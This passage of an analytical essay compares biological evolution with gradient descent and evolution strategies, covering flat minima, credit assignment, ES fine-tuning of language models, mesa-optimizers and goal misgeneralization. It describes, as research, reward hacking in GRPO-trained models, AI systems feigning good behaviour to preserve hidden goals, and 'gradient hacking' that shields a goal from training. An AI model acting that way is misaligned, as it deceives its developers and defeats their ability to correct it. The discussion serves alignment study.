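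Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. Their organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. The two programs in each of these 12 pairs then competed at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program, which lay in a flatter region, won once the mutation rate was high enough.

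The 12 pairs were the ones with a large gap in speed, so the experiment shows that flatness can outweigh a large speed disadvantage, but it doesn't show how often evolution produces such a trade-off.

The corresponding idea for SGD is the flat-minima hypothesis. As Kucharavy and colleagues state it, only flat minima can withstand the noise from minibatches, so SGD tends to end up in them, and networks at flat minima do better on new data. Wilke and colleagues' result resembles the claim about where SGD ends up, but not the claim about new data, because they didn't test the digital organisms on tasks the organisms hadn't evolved to do.

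Evolution and SGD can both favor flat regions, but for different reasons. A digital organism in a flat region outcompetes others because more of its mutated offspring survive. SGD leaves a sharp minimum because its steps overshoot. If the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature, a step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, each step takes the network farther from the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.1, the network can't settle in a minimum whose curvature is greater than 20, even without minibatch noise.

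Once a network fits every training example exactly, SGD stops moving even if a flatter region is nearby. Mutations don't stop when a population reaches a peak, so the population would keep shifting toward flatter regions. A researcher who treated the two processes as the same would fail to predict this difference.

Evidence on whether flat minima help with new data is mixed. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained with large batches, which make training less noisy, ended in sharper minima and did worse on new data. In the same year, Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can depend on how the weights are written down. For example, suppose a network outputs abx and the correct output is x. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both give the correct output for every x, including new data. But if the loss is (ab − 1)², the sharpness, measured as the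 greatest curvature, is 4 at the first pair of weights and about 200 at the second.

Kucharavy and colleagues put each layer on a common scale before measuring flatness, which reduces this problem. Biologists associate flat fitness peaks with tolerance of mutations, so the researchers expected flat minima to make a network robust, through redundant ways of recognizing the same thing, but not better at generalizing.

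Three types of network were trained on eight of the ten handwritten digits, with the other two kept hidden. A wide network trained with batches of 4 images and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, ended in a flat minimum. A narrow network and a wide one, both trained with batches of 128 and no dropout, ended in sharp minima. The network in the flat minimum held up better when 10, 25 or 50 percent of the input was corrupted. However, it was no better at generalizing to the hidden digits, and once they were revealed, it didn't learn them any faster, apart from the head start it had from having learned the first eight digits better.

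This result fits the biological prediction, but the experiment doesn't isolate flatness. The wide, sharp network shows that width alone didn't cause the difference, but the flat network also differed from it in batch size and dropout. Dropout was applied to the inputs as well, which trained the network directly to recognize digits with parts missing, so dropout alone could explain the robustness. Generalizing to digits that a network has never seen is also harder than what most people mean when they claim that flat minima generalize, which is that a network recognizes new examples of familiar digits.

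Kucharavy and colleagues tested another prediction from the same biological model, about how often a random change helps. About half of the changes lowered the loss in a network with random weights, and none did in a fully trained network. We learn little about evolution from these results, because about half of all tiny changes go downhill on any smooth slope, and none do at the bottom of a valley. The informative case was a trained network that had just been given the hidden digits, like a well-adapted population whose environment changes. The model predicts that only a minority of changes will help then, and Kucharavy and colleagues report a close match.

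### Selection for selectability

A 2026 LessWrong essay attempts a more ambitious transfer, arguing that evolution favours genomes whose common mutations produce useful changes. If the environment alternates between favouring tall, bold animals and short, shy ones, a lineage that can switch between these combinations with a single mutation will recover faster after each change than one that needs several. Its average advantage is st/T, where s is the disadvantage of being poorly adapted, t is the number of generations saved after each change, and T is the number of generations between changes. If s is 20 percent, t is 50 and T is 1,000, the advantage is 1 percent.

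The essay compares this with a change that occurs as a network learns. At any point, training can change some of a network's outputs more easily than others. In some networks this pattern stays nearly fixed, while in others training reshapes it so that the outputs change most easily in directions useful for the task. The essay likens the fixed pattern to selection among existing variants, and the reshaping to the evolution of a more selectable genome. It gives little weight to the similarity between the equations for the two processes, and more to surprising phenomena they share. For instance, heritable variation in animals tends to be concentrated in a few combinations of traits, and engineers can often adapt a large language model to a new task by adjusting its weights in relatively few directions.

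A commenter objected that a mutation usually spreads because it helps its bearer now, and rarely because it makes later mutations more useful. Recombination can also separate it from the later mutations it would have helped. The essay's author largely agreed, saying that evolution seldom favors future flexibility at the expense of present fitness. The author suggested instead that selection does not act on very small reductions in fitness, so arrangements that cause them can persist and later prove useful.

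Gradient descent can reshape a network's responses without a changing environment. For example, suppose a network that outputs b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) starts with every weight at 0.1 and is trained on a fixed set of examples to output x₁. At the start, a small step in the weights can change its output equally for an input with only x₁ and an input with only x₂. By the end, b and a₁ are near 1 and a₂ is near 0, and the network is about twice as responsive to x₁ as to x₂ by the measure the essay uses. The evolutionary explanation requires repeated changes in the environment and lineages that differ in how fast they recover, and this network has neither.

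The essay also argues in the opposite direction, that if both processes show some phenomenon, nothing peculiar to neural networks can explain it. That doesn't follow, because the same phenomenon can have different causes. Evolution can favour flat regions because mutated offspring survive there, and gradient descent can favour them because its steps overshoot sharp ones, so an explanation of the network's behaviour may still have to mention features that only the network has.

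### A test for claimed predictions

Anyone using evolution to predict something about networks should first identify the finding and the features of evolution that produce it, then check which of those features training lacks or has in a different form. If none of these differences affects the outcome, the prediction carries over. If one might, they need either to show that it is irrelevant, as physicists did for fluids, or to find evidence from networks at the stage where the difference would show. They should also check that evolution has supplied cases in the relevant circumstances, and ask what result in a network would count against the prediction.

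The shared description clearly supports the prediction that a design is hard to reach if every small change toward it makes things worse, because this depends only on taking small steps and tending to keep improvements, which both processes do. Evolution alone is not enough evidence that training will produce goals its makers didn't choose. The goals that a score produces depend on how each process changes the parts responsible for success, and the two processes differ a great deal in this respect.

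## How each process assigns credit to its parts

A wolf that freezes to death in its first winter may have had thousands of genes that worked well and one that gave it a thin coat, but it passes on none of them. Natural selection acts against the thin-coat gene only because, across many wolves with different combinations of genes, those with that gene die young more often.

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a system caused its success or failure, and changing those parts. Backpropagation computes a separate slope for every parameter from a single batch of examples, like the −8 and −5 in the earlier toy network. Computing the billion slopes of a billion-parameter network takes roughly as much computation as running the network two more times.

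Each slope measures how the error changes when one parameter moves and the others stay fixed. Suppose a network outputs a + b, the target is 1, the loss is the squared error, and both parameters start at 0. Both slopes are −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, each parameter rises by 1, so the output jumps to 2 and the error is as large as before. Either change alone would have brought the output to 1. A smaller learning rate avoids this overshoot, so the credit is accurate only for small steps.

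### Hitchhiking and interference

Suppose an animal carries a mutation that lowers its fitness by 2 percent, and a new mutation raises its fitness by 5 percent. If the species reproduces asexually, every descendant inherits both. Together they give a net advantage of about 3 percent, so the harmful mutation spreads along with the helpful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. If raising one parameter reduced the loss and raising another increased it, SGD would raise the first and lower the second in the same step.

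Asexual populations also lose helpful mutations when one lineage displaces another. Any that were found only in the displaced lineage have to arise again. Biologists call this clonal interference, and it limits Sourbut's derivation to rare mutations in asexual populations.

Recombination helps with both problems. It can put helpful mutations from different lineages into one animal, and it can separate a helpful mutation from a harmful neighbour. It separates them less often the closer they are on the chromosome. If a helpful mutation takes 400 generations to spread and recombination separates it from its neighbour in one birth in a hundred, only about 2 percent of lines of descent keep the two together throughout. At one birth in 10,000, 96 percent do. Hitchhiking therefore persists in sexual species, but mostly between close neighbours.

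In 1999, the physicist David MacKay estimated how much faster a population gains information when it reproduces sexually. He calculated that a population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation alone supplies the variation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the genome size in bits. For a genome of a million bits, this is about a thousand bits per generation.

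Suppose that each of a million sites is in its good state in half of the population, that recombination has shuffled the sites thoroughly, and that fitness depends on how many are good. Individuals then average 500,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 500, which is half the square root of the number of sites. If only the better half breeds, the average rises by about 400. Recombination restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Without recombination, the best of a thousand individuals might start with 1,600 more good sites than average, but once its descendants have taken over, they are all alike. Further progress then depends on new mutations, which mostly change one site at a time.

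MacKay's figure assumes strong selection and sites that contribute independently. In an earlier calculation that also allowed for sex, the information behind any one part of an organism typically grew by only a small fraction of a bit per generation. Luck also slows selection. If a gene raises the probability of survival from 50 to 51 percent, it takes about 20,000 animals with the gene and 20,000 without it to distinguish the difference clearly from luck.

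A billion slopes carry fewer than a billion bits of useful information, because slopes from a small batch are noisy and many are redundant. Gradient descent still gets far more detailed information than evolution does about how each part affects the result.

Reinforcement learning on language models lies in between. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard policy-gradient method, each complete answer gets one reward. Backpropagation computes how each weight affected the probability of each word, but not which words made the answer correct. Training therefore raises the probability of every word in an above-average answer, including any pointless digression. The digression hitchhikes on the correct answer, but over many attempts it loses this advantage if it appears just as often in wrong answers, much as a hitchhiking gene loses its advantage when recombination eventually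 separates it from the beneficial gene.

### How closely random trials match the gradient

A process that can't compute the gradient has to try changes and compare the results. We can measure how well this works by the cosine of the angle between the resulting step and the gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a space of n parameters, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.001 for a million parameters. If we take the gradient as one of n perpendicular axes, the squares of a direction's cosines with those axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each square averages 1/n.

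Evolution strategies improve on this by averaging many random changes, weighted by their scores. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analysed the case where the score rises along a straight slope. If α is the step size and k the number of trials, the average step has

movement along the gradient = α, and sideways movement = α√((n − 1)/k)

More trials leave the useful movement unchanged and cancel some of the rest. The cosine is therefore about

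√(k/(n + k))

With a million parameters, the cosine between the update and the gradient is 0.01 for 100 trials, 0.1 for 10,000 trials, and 0.71 for a million trials. With 30 trials on a language model that has 7 billion parameters, each unit of movement along the gradient comes with about 15,000 units of movement perpendicular to it.

This calculation assumes that the slope explains all the differences between the scores. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also allow for other causes. If the slope explains a share s of the variation in scores, the fraction of the squared movement that lies along the gradient is

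(1 + (k + 1)s) / (n + (k + 1)s)

When s is 1, this is nearly k/(n + k). When s is 0, it falls to 1/n, no better than a blind step.

Picking a single good direction by luck is harder still. Kucharavy and colleagues give the chance that a random direction in n dimensions lands within an angle α of the gradient (here α is an angle, not a step size):

f = ½ I((n − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²α

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, a standard function for areas on spheres. The chance of landing within 30 degrees, which was one in six with two parameters, falls to about one in 3,500 with ten and to less than one in 10³⁰ with a hundred.

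Half of all random directions go uphill at least slightly, so a process can improve a large network without following the gradient closely, even though these numbers make random trials look hopeless. Whether it does improve depends on how much harm the sideways movement does.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers had used evolution strategies on networks of a few million parameters at most, often with 10,000 or more trials per step. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to fine-tune every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 trials per step. Fine-tuning means adjusting a model that has already had its long initial training on text.

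Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and PPO, both gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. Evolution strategies achieved the highest accuracy on all seven models. On a model with 3 billion parameters, they raised accuracy from 10 percent to 60.5 percent, while GRPO reached 32.5 percent and PPO reached 20.1 percent. Each method evaluated the same total number of training examples.

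Later comparisons were closer. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also used 30 trials, and trained two smaller models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3 percent for evolution strategies and at most 14.8 percent for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues reported 53.0 and 56.4 percent. GRPO's score rose far more between the two studies than the score for evolution strategies did, so the way Qiu and colleagues set up GRPO probably explains much of the large lead they found for evolution strategies.

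Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading questions. With 300 steps of 30 trials each, evolution strategies beat GRPO by 1.5 to about 5 points on every task. Together, the three studies show that a method without derivatives can compete with gradient methods at this scale, at least for fine-tuning.

The two methods nevertheless change the weights very differently. After 100 steps on Countdown, the evolution strategy in the study by Hoy and colleagues had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. Nearly all of this movement was a random walk. If the score didn't depend on the weights at all, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

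α²Tn/k

With the experiment's step size of 0.00075, 100 steps, 30 trials and 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks and 400 steps, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. The changes that taught the model the four tasks add very little to the total distance.

Drift on this scale can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but with evolution strategies the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10 percent below its best, while with GRPO it stayed steady. GRPO left about 95 percent of the weights almost unchanged, whereas the evolution strategy changed nearly all of them.

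Hoy's group found milder and more mixed effects. After training on all four tasks in turn, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training longer on each task made the model forget earlier tasks much more. This fits the random walk, which carries the model farther from its starting point with every step, whether or not it is still learning.

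Qiu and colleagues also reported a difference in reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its makers didn't want. They rewarded models for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty, and the researchers saw no hacking in them.

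Their explanation is that evolution strategies score a whole neighbourhood of networks. A trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights scores badly when random changes disturb them, so the average step doesn't move toward it. This is plausible for fragile tricks, but a trick that survives small changes to the weights would still earn its reward. One simple task with four runs per setting is also weak evidence about reward hacking in general.

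### Why thirty trials can be enough

The cosine with the full gradient is tiny because the calculation counts every parameter. If the score depends on only 100 directions out of several billion, 30 trials give a cosine of √(30/130), or about 0.48, within those 100 directions, which is a fairly good estimate of the gradient. The trials also move the network in billions of other directions, but those movements don't affect the score.

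Qiu and colleagues suggested something like this, noting earlier evidence that fine-tuning a language model requires changes in relatively few directions. The drift that Hoy's group measured supports their suggestion. If many directions had mattered, the score would have constrained the weights, and they would have moved less far than the formula predicts.

The number of trials needed depends on the task, as this account predicts. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that large populations were necessary for pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from text. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the network has nearly everything still to learn, whereas improving a model that can already do arithmetic and use English may depend on only a few directions. Fine-tuning sometimes needs more trials too. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*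 (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 trials per step but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were less sensitive to the number of trials.

The number of trials needed also depends on the reward. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pair of opposite changes can be enough when the reward reflects small improvements, while a reward that only marks answers right or wrong has seemed to need about 30 trials. Most small changes leave such a coarse reward the same, so they provide nothing to learn from.

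*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more sceptical of the direct method, which it calls "ineffective and unstable" for language models. It argues that with so few trials, most of each step is at right angles to the useful direction, and it recommends searching a much smaller space chosen to contain directions relevant to the task. The geometry is right, but it doesn't make the method ineffective if most of the sideways movement doesn't hurt performance on the task. The forgetting in the other studies suggests that the concern about stability is better founded.

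Dailey's group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, again testing 30 altered copies per step. For much of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

For example, suppose the current network scores 100 and is near a curved peak, where the curvature lowers the score by 10 points for a random change of a certain length. The slope adds or subtracts 1 point depending on the direction of the change, so the altered networks score 91 or 89. Both are worse than the current network, but the difference between them shows which direction is uphill. A step one-twentieth as long in that direction gains 0.05 points from the slope. The loss from curvature shrinks with the square of the length, so it is only 0.025 points, and the network improves.

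A process that kept the best of the 31 networks would always keep the current one. Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a short step toward the best of the 30, which worked, but not as well as averaging them all. This result counts against Kucharavy and colleagues' suggestion that averaging is counterproductive because good directions tend to be at right angles to one another. In the linear calculation, the best of 30 random directions has a cosine about twice that of a typical direction, while the weighted average has a cosine more than five times that of a typical direction.

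Evolution strategies are an imperfect model of natural selection because even their worst trials help determine the next step, whereas an animal without offspring passes on no genes.

### Removing a costly goal

Better credit assignment could make inner misalignment less likely. If an unwanted goal raises the loss, gradient descent changes the weights responsible. Natural selection can remove a harmful drive only if heritable variants with less of it arise, and even then the difference in fitness may be too small for selection to act on. In a population of 10,000, drift largely determines the fate of a variant that lowers fitness by well below about one part in 20,000. The drive may also spread because its genes are close to helpful ones on the same chromosome.

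SGD has no such threshold in principle. Suppose an unwanted goal has strength c and adds 0.0005c² to the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies c by 0.9999 on average, so after 23,000 steps the goal has a tenth of its original strength. Pope's point about search spaces strengthens this case, because a network's goal is in the weights that training changes.

But in a real network, no single weight holds a goal. The same weights may support both an unwanted goal and a useful ability, and every small change that weakens the goal may also damage the ability. In that case, gradient descent tends to keep both, even if a network with different weights could have the ability without the goal.

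An unwanted goal may also add almost nothing to the training loss if an AI behaves well to preserve its influence, as Christiano and Yudkowsky expect very capable systems to do. Some AI safety writers go further and imagine gradient hacking, in which a system deliberately behaves so that training preserves its goal. One reply is that planning a pretence takes up capacity the network could use for the task, so gradient descent may still favour a network that doesn't pretend. This is a reasonable expectation if the pretence takes a lot of capacity, but if the same planning also helps the system perform the task, gradient descent could strengthen it instead.

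### Goals that cost nothing in training

The earlier example of a lamp and a button shows what happens when an unwanted goal has no cost at all. Let p be how strongly a network is drawn to light and q how strongly it is drawn to pressing the button. In every training example the two go together, so the network's response is p + q. If the correct response is 1, the loss is

(p + q − 1)²

Both slopes are 2(p + q − 1), so SGD changes p and q by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A network that starts with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 ends with p = 0.3 and q = 0.7. Both slopes are then zero, so training stops with the network still drawn mostly to the button.

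We can now add examples in which the lamp is lit without anyone pressing the button, and the correct response is still 1. The network responds with 0.3, and the slope is −1.4 for p and zero for q. We can also add examples in which someone presses a disconnected button, and the correct response is 0. Here the slope is zero for p and 1.4 for q. Training on all three kinds of example leads to p = 1 and q = 0. So gradient descent can remove the unwanted goal efficiently, but only after someone has supplied data on which the goal causes mistakes.

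Critics of the comparison with evolution are right that developers can choose examples that separate the goals, and that the slopes will then identify the fault. But defenders are right that precise slopes don't help when the data doesn't contain the distinction, and a developer who has never thought of disconnected buttons won't include one.

On the original examples, evolution strategies hold p + q near 1 but let the difference between p and q drift at random, so the network may become more attracted to the button or less. Natural selection likewise lets a trait drift if it doesn't affect fitness. Mutations also tend to break whatever selection isn't maintaining, which is partly why many fish in dark caves have lost their eyes. An idle drive can decay the same way, whereas plain SGD would preserve it exactly.

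Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes parts of the network that do nothing in training. The attraction to the button remains because it produces part of the correct response. In the example, slight weight decay would bring p and q to about 0.5 each and leave them there. Under both gradient descent and selection, a proxy that is useful in training survives for that reason.

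### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Natural selection also gives credit to genes that don't benefit the organism. Animals that reproduce sexually usually have two copies of each gene, and each copy normally has an even chance of being passed to each offspring. Some variants raise their own chance. Male mice that carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype make some sperm with it and some without, but the t haplotype disables the sperm that lack it, so most of their offspring inherit it.

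Suppose carriers pass a variant to 90 percent of their offspring instead of 50 percent. While the variant is rare, it can spread even if it cuts each carrier's number of offspring by up to 44 percent, because 0.9 × 0.56 is slightly more than the usual 0.5. Biologists call such variants selfish genetic elements. Transposable elements, another kind, copy themselves to new places in the genome. Mitochondria pass to the next generation only through the egg, and in some plants they stop the plant from making pollen, which leaves it more resources for seeds.

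Selfish genetic elements succeed because they can become more common through copying even when they don't help the organism. When every gene has an equal chance of being passed on and recombination keeps changing which other genes it is inherited with, a gene spreads mainly by helping the organisms that carry it. Genes that suppress selfish elements can also spread, because they would otherwise be affected by the harm those elements do to the organism.

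Plain SGD has no equivalent of a gene that biases its own transmission, because parameters aren't transmitted. Each parameter has a fixed place in the network and a single value, and it can't copy itself or take over another parameter's place. Each update subtracts the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter.

Parts of a network can stay unchanged during training, however. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative on every training example, the loss has zero slope with respect to the weights leading into the unit, so plain SGD never changes them. But such a unit persists without spreading, and it has no effect on the network's output on the training data. A part may instead persist because changing it would raise the loss, but then it is helping to keep the loss low, so it isn't selfish in the biologists' sense.

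A closer counterpart would need some form of copying outside the update. If developers train a new model on text that older models wrote, a phrase the older models use often may become common in the new model, whether or not it improves the answers. In that case, a pattern in the text spreads, and the developers can filter it out before training.

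## What trained networks show about the goals that training produces

Researchers can learn what training does to a network by training one and examining it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* treats this as a reason to stop using evolution as evidence. Similarly, nobody should estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million when reports from the war itself exist. The post argues that comparisons with evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but even poor evidence from trained networks is now better.

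This is right about networks similar to those researchers have tested. Applying the results to a far more powerful AI is also an extrapolation, though probably a smaller one than extrapolating from animals. Whether networks or animals are the better guide, researchers can now test two premises of the argument from evolution experimentally: that training produces systems that search for good actions, and that such systems pursue proxies.

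### Gradient descent inside a transformer

When Hubinger and colleagues described inner optimizers in 2019, nobody had an example from a trained network. In-context learning in language models later provided a candidate.

Language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers that combine information from different positions in a text. One position supplies a query, and the other positions supply keys and values. The layer adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

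von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x. A linear model that starts with a weight of zero and takes one gradient step on half the average squared error will predict

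(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention layer computes the same sum if its values are the answers, its keys are the example inputs and its query is the new input. Suppose the examples are x = 1 with answer 2 and x = 2 with answer 4, the new input is 3, and the learning rate η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer multiplies the query by each key to get 3 and 6, multiplies these by the answers 2 and 4, and adds the products to get 30. It then multiplies this total by 0.2 and also predicts 6.

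The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on random linear problems, each with a new rule and ten examples of ten numbers. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for curvature.

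These layers left out softmax, the step in standard attention that turns the matches into weights adding up to one, and were trained only on regression problems. The researchers expected the result to "only explain a limited part of a complex process". *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by some of the same people, proposed the bolder hypothesis that training on next-token prediction produces a gradient-based optimizer of this kind inside the network.

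Later theory has qualified that hypothesis. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained transformer implements one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does something else. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a layer trained on answers produced by gradient descent learned a different algorithm, which rescales the gradient, so knowing how the answers were produced was not enough to identify what the network had learned.

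Other recent proofs show more of what a transformer could do in principle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows how one could perform gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that when the context contains earlier answers and their scores, attention can combine the answers much as policy-gradient reinforcement learning does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

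Evidence from ordinary language models is less favourable. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B. The two differed in how they changed the model's outputs and in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples together sums their gradients, so their order doesn't affect it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that in-context learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, parts of the attention layers that extract a compact representation of the task. This is closer to recognizing a task than to running an optimizer. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the mechanism as an open question.

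Gradient descent can produce an optimizer inside a network, at least in small transformers trained on suitable problems. This optimizer's objective is to fit the examples in its context, and it does not plan for anything outside the text, so there is little reason to fear it.

### An argument withdrawn and reinstated

The same results led one critic of the evolution comparison to give up an argument for a time. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* claims that genes are good at building loops and weights are bad at it. An optimizer needs loops because it has to propose and evaluate options repeatedly. A neuron fires many times in a lifetime, so one mutation can add a structure that goes on adjusting a brain for years. A transformer uses each weight only at its own layer in a forward pass (the run from input to output), so evaluating ten options in turn would seem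 to require ten copies of the same machinery in successive layers. The critic thought gradient descent was very unlikely to build these copies, because it adjusts each weight as if all the others stayed fixed.

Before finishing the post, the author found a paper on gradient descent inside transformers, concluded that experiments had refuted the argument years earlier, and published the draft with an admission of the mistake. One commenter explained that attention is already close to a gradient step, so each layer can find one without help from the other layers. Another asked why the author had conceded so much, since showing that weights can build an optimizer doesn't show that genes have no advantage in building one.

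A third commenter recommended *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critical post whose author had read two of the papers and found both disappointing. The critic of the evolution comparison then returned to the argument, saying that an odd variant of gradient descent in a simplified transformer, trained on very specific problems, doesn't tell us much about loops in general.

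That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the argument has other weaknesses. Parts that are useful only together can still grow together under gradient descent. Suppose a network outputs ab and the target is 1. If a and b are both exactly 0, the slope of the squared error is zero for both, so neither changes. If both start at 0.1, as they might after random initialization, both slopes are about −0.2, so each step raises both, and each makes the other more useful as it grows.

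A transformer may not need a separate layer for every step of a search, either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a k-layer transformer that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a network of paths, so six layers give 9 steps and ten layers give 129. Gradient training can reach this design, but only with carefully chosen examples of written reasoning. Language models that reason in text also reuse all their weights for every word, so their computation loops across forward passes.

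### Whether training favours search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 LessWrong post, makes a different objection. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours simple systems, and that a search with a simple objective is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The post replies that compact programs can be very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. A human programmer may accept a slow program to save effort, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so evaluating options it will reject leaves less computation for better heuristics.

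Hubinger and colleagues' toy model counted the bits needed to specify search ability but left out the computation needed to run the search, which this objection adds. The objection also gives a reason to expect evolution and gradient descent to differ, because a genome's small size favours compact designs, while a large network has no such bottleneck.

Much of the discussion under the post concerned what counts as search. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, meant any general method of solving problems, and pointed out that people rarely list all their options but instead break a problem into parts and look for analogies. The post's author thought this definition so broad that it would include solving equations by a fixed procedure. Another commenter expected a mixture of search and learned habits, with the habits making the search far more efficient. The author agreed that networks might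 already be learning such mixtures, and also allowed an exception for tasks such as random mazes, where no shortcut replaces looking ahead.

Sokoban is a task of that kind. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of search in a network trained on Sokoban, although nobody had built planning into it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the procedure from the weights.

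The network stores its plan in grids of numbers called path channels, with one number for each square of the board. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means that a box there will later move right. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

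Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by interfering with the channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Changing the box and agent channels directly made the network take a different move about 88 percent of the time. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

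The researchers conclude that inner optimizers that act to reach a goal exist. This seems right by Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, since the network builds, compares and rejects plans. The network also uses a small proxy for path length. Its reward fell by 0.1 for every move, but its path channels don't represent how long a path is. It usually takes the shorter path only because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Its main goal, getting boxes onto targets, matched what they had rewarded.

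The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it runs the same layers several times for each move. The argument about loops excluded recurrent networks, which its author found "a bit more" frightening. Sokoban also falls under the exception for mazes, so the result is consistent with both objections. It also shows that neither objection rules out inner search altogether.

Planning in language models is harder to establish. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) replicated the finding on open models and cites Hanna and Ameisen's argument that such planning emerges as models get larger. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that researchers often mistake being able to read a future word from a network's internal activity for evidence of planning. The network may not use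 that information, so the test is whether changing the activity changes the output. In the Sokoban network, interventions based on readings of the agent's own movements changed the next move in only 21 percent of attempts, compared with 53 percent for interventions on the channels themselves.

Planning a rhyme is also very different from having a goal of one's own, because the plan lasts for only one line and serves the user's request.

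### Running past the coin

A network can acquire a proxy without searching, so there is a simpler way to test for proxies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

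They call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, which is close to what happened with human drives.

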